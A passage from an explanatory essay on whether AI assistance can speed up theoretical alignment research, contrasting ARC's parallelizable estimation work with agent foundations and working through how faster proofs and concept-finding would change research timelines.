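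None of those results concerns alignment, but ARC has begun to use similar systems. According to Antena 3, Winer asked ChatGPT to state one of his conjectures precisely, which took 77 seconds, and then to prove or disprove it. ChatGPT replied that the conjecture was plausibly true and gave several pages of unfinished analysis. Winer told it to try harder, and it worked for more than two hours while he directed eight other AI agents. He then asked it to look harder for counterexamples. Newmoney's *AI*, a Greek account of the same profile, reports that he increasingly relies on AI and has it explore several mathematical problems at once.

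This shows that a theorist finds AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI has solved one of the theory's main problems. ARC's work is also unusually well suited to AI assistance. Winer calls the research "extremely parallelizable", because different people can look for estimation methods for different kinds of network, and each problem has a clear test of success. Agent foundations often lacks such a test. Altair and his colleagues are still deciding which mathematical objects to study, and a system that proves theorems can't help much until someone has chosen what to prove.

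Suppose a theory needs 15 years of finding the right concepts and five years of proofs. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the total falls only from 20 years to 15.5. If AI also doubles the speed of finding concepts, the total falls to eight years. The argument that theory is too slow therefore depends largely on whether AI can help with the conceptual part. That part is also harder to check, since software can confirm that a proof is valid but not that its definition of agency is good.

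People would also need to understand the results. Reese Pathak, a statistician who visited ARC, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proofs and told Winer that the reasoning seemed alien and that he could no longer follow some of it. A valid proof that nobody understands might still be enough for ARC if it showed that an estimate was reliable. It would be less useful for agent foundations, because Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory to help people understand why they could trust a system.

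Theoretical results may still come too late even if AI speeds up the research, because the same systems can help developers build more capable AI. Theorists gain time only if AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up the developers'.
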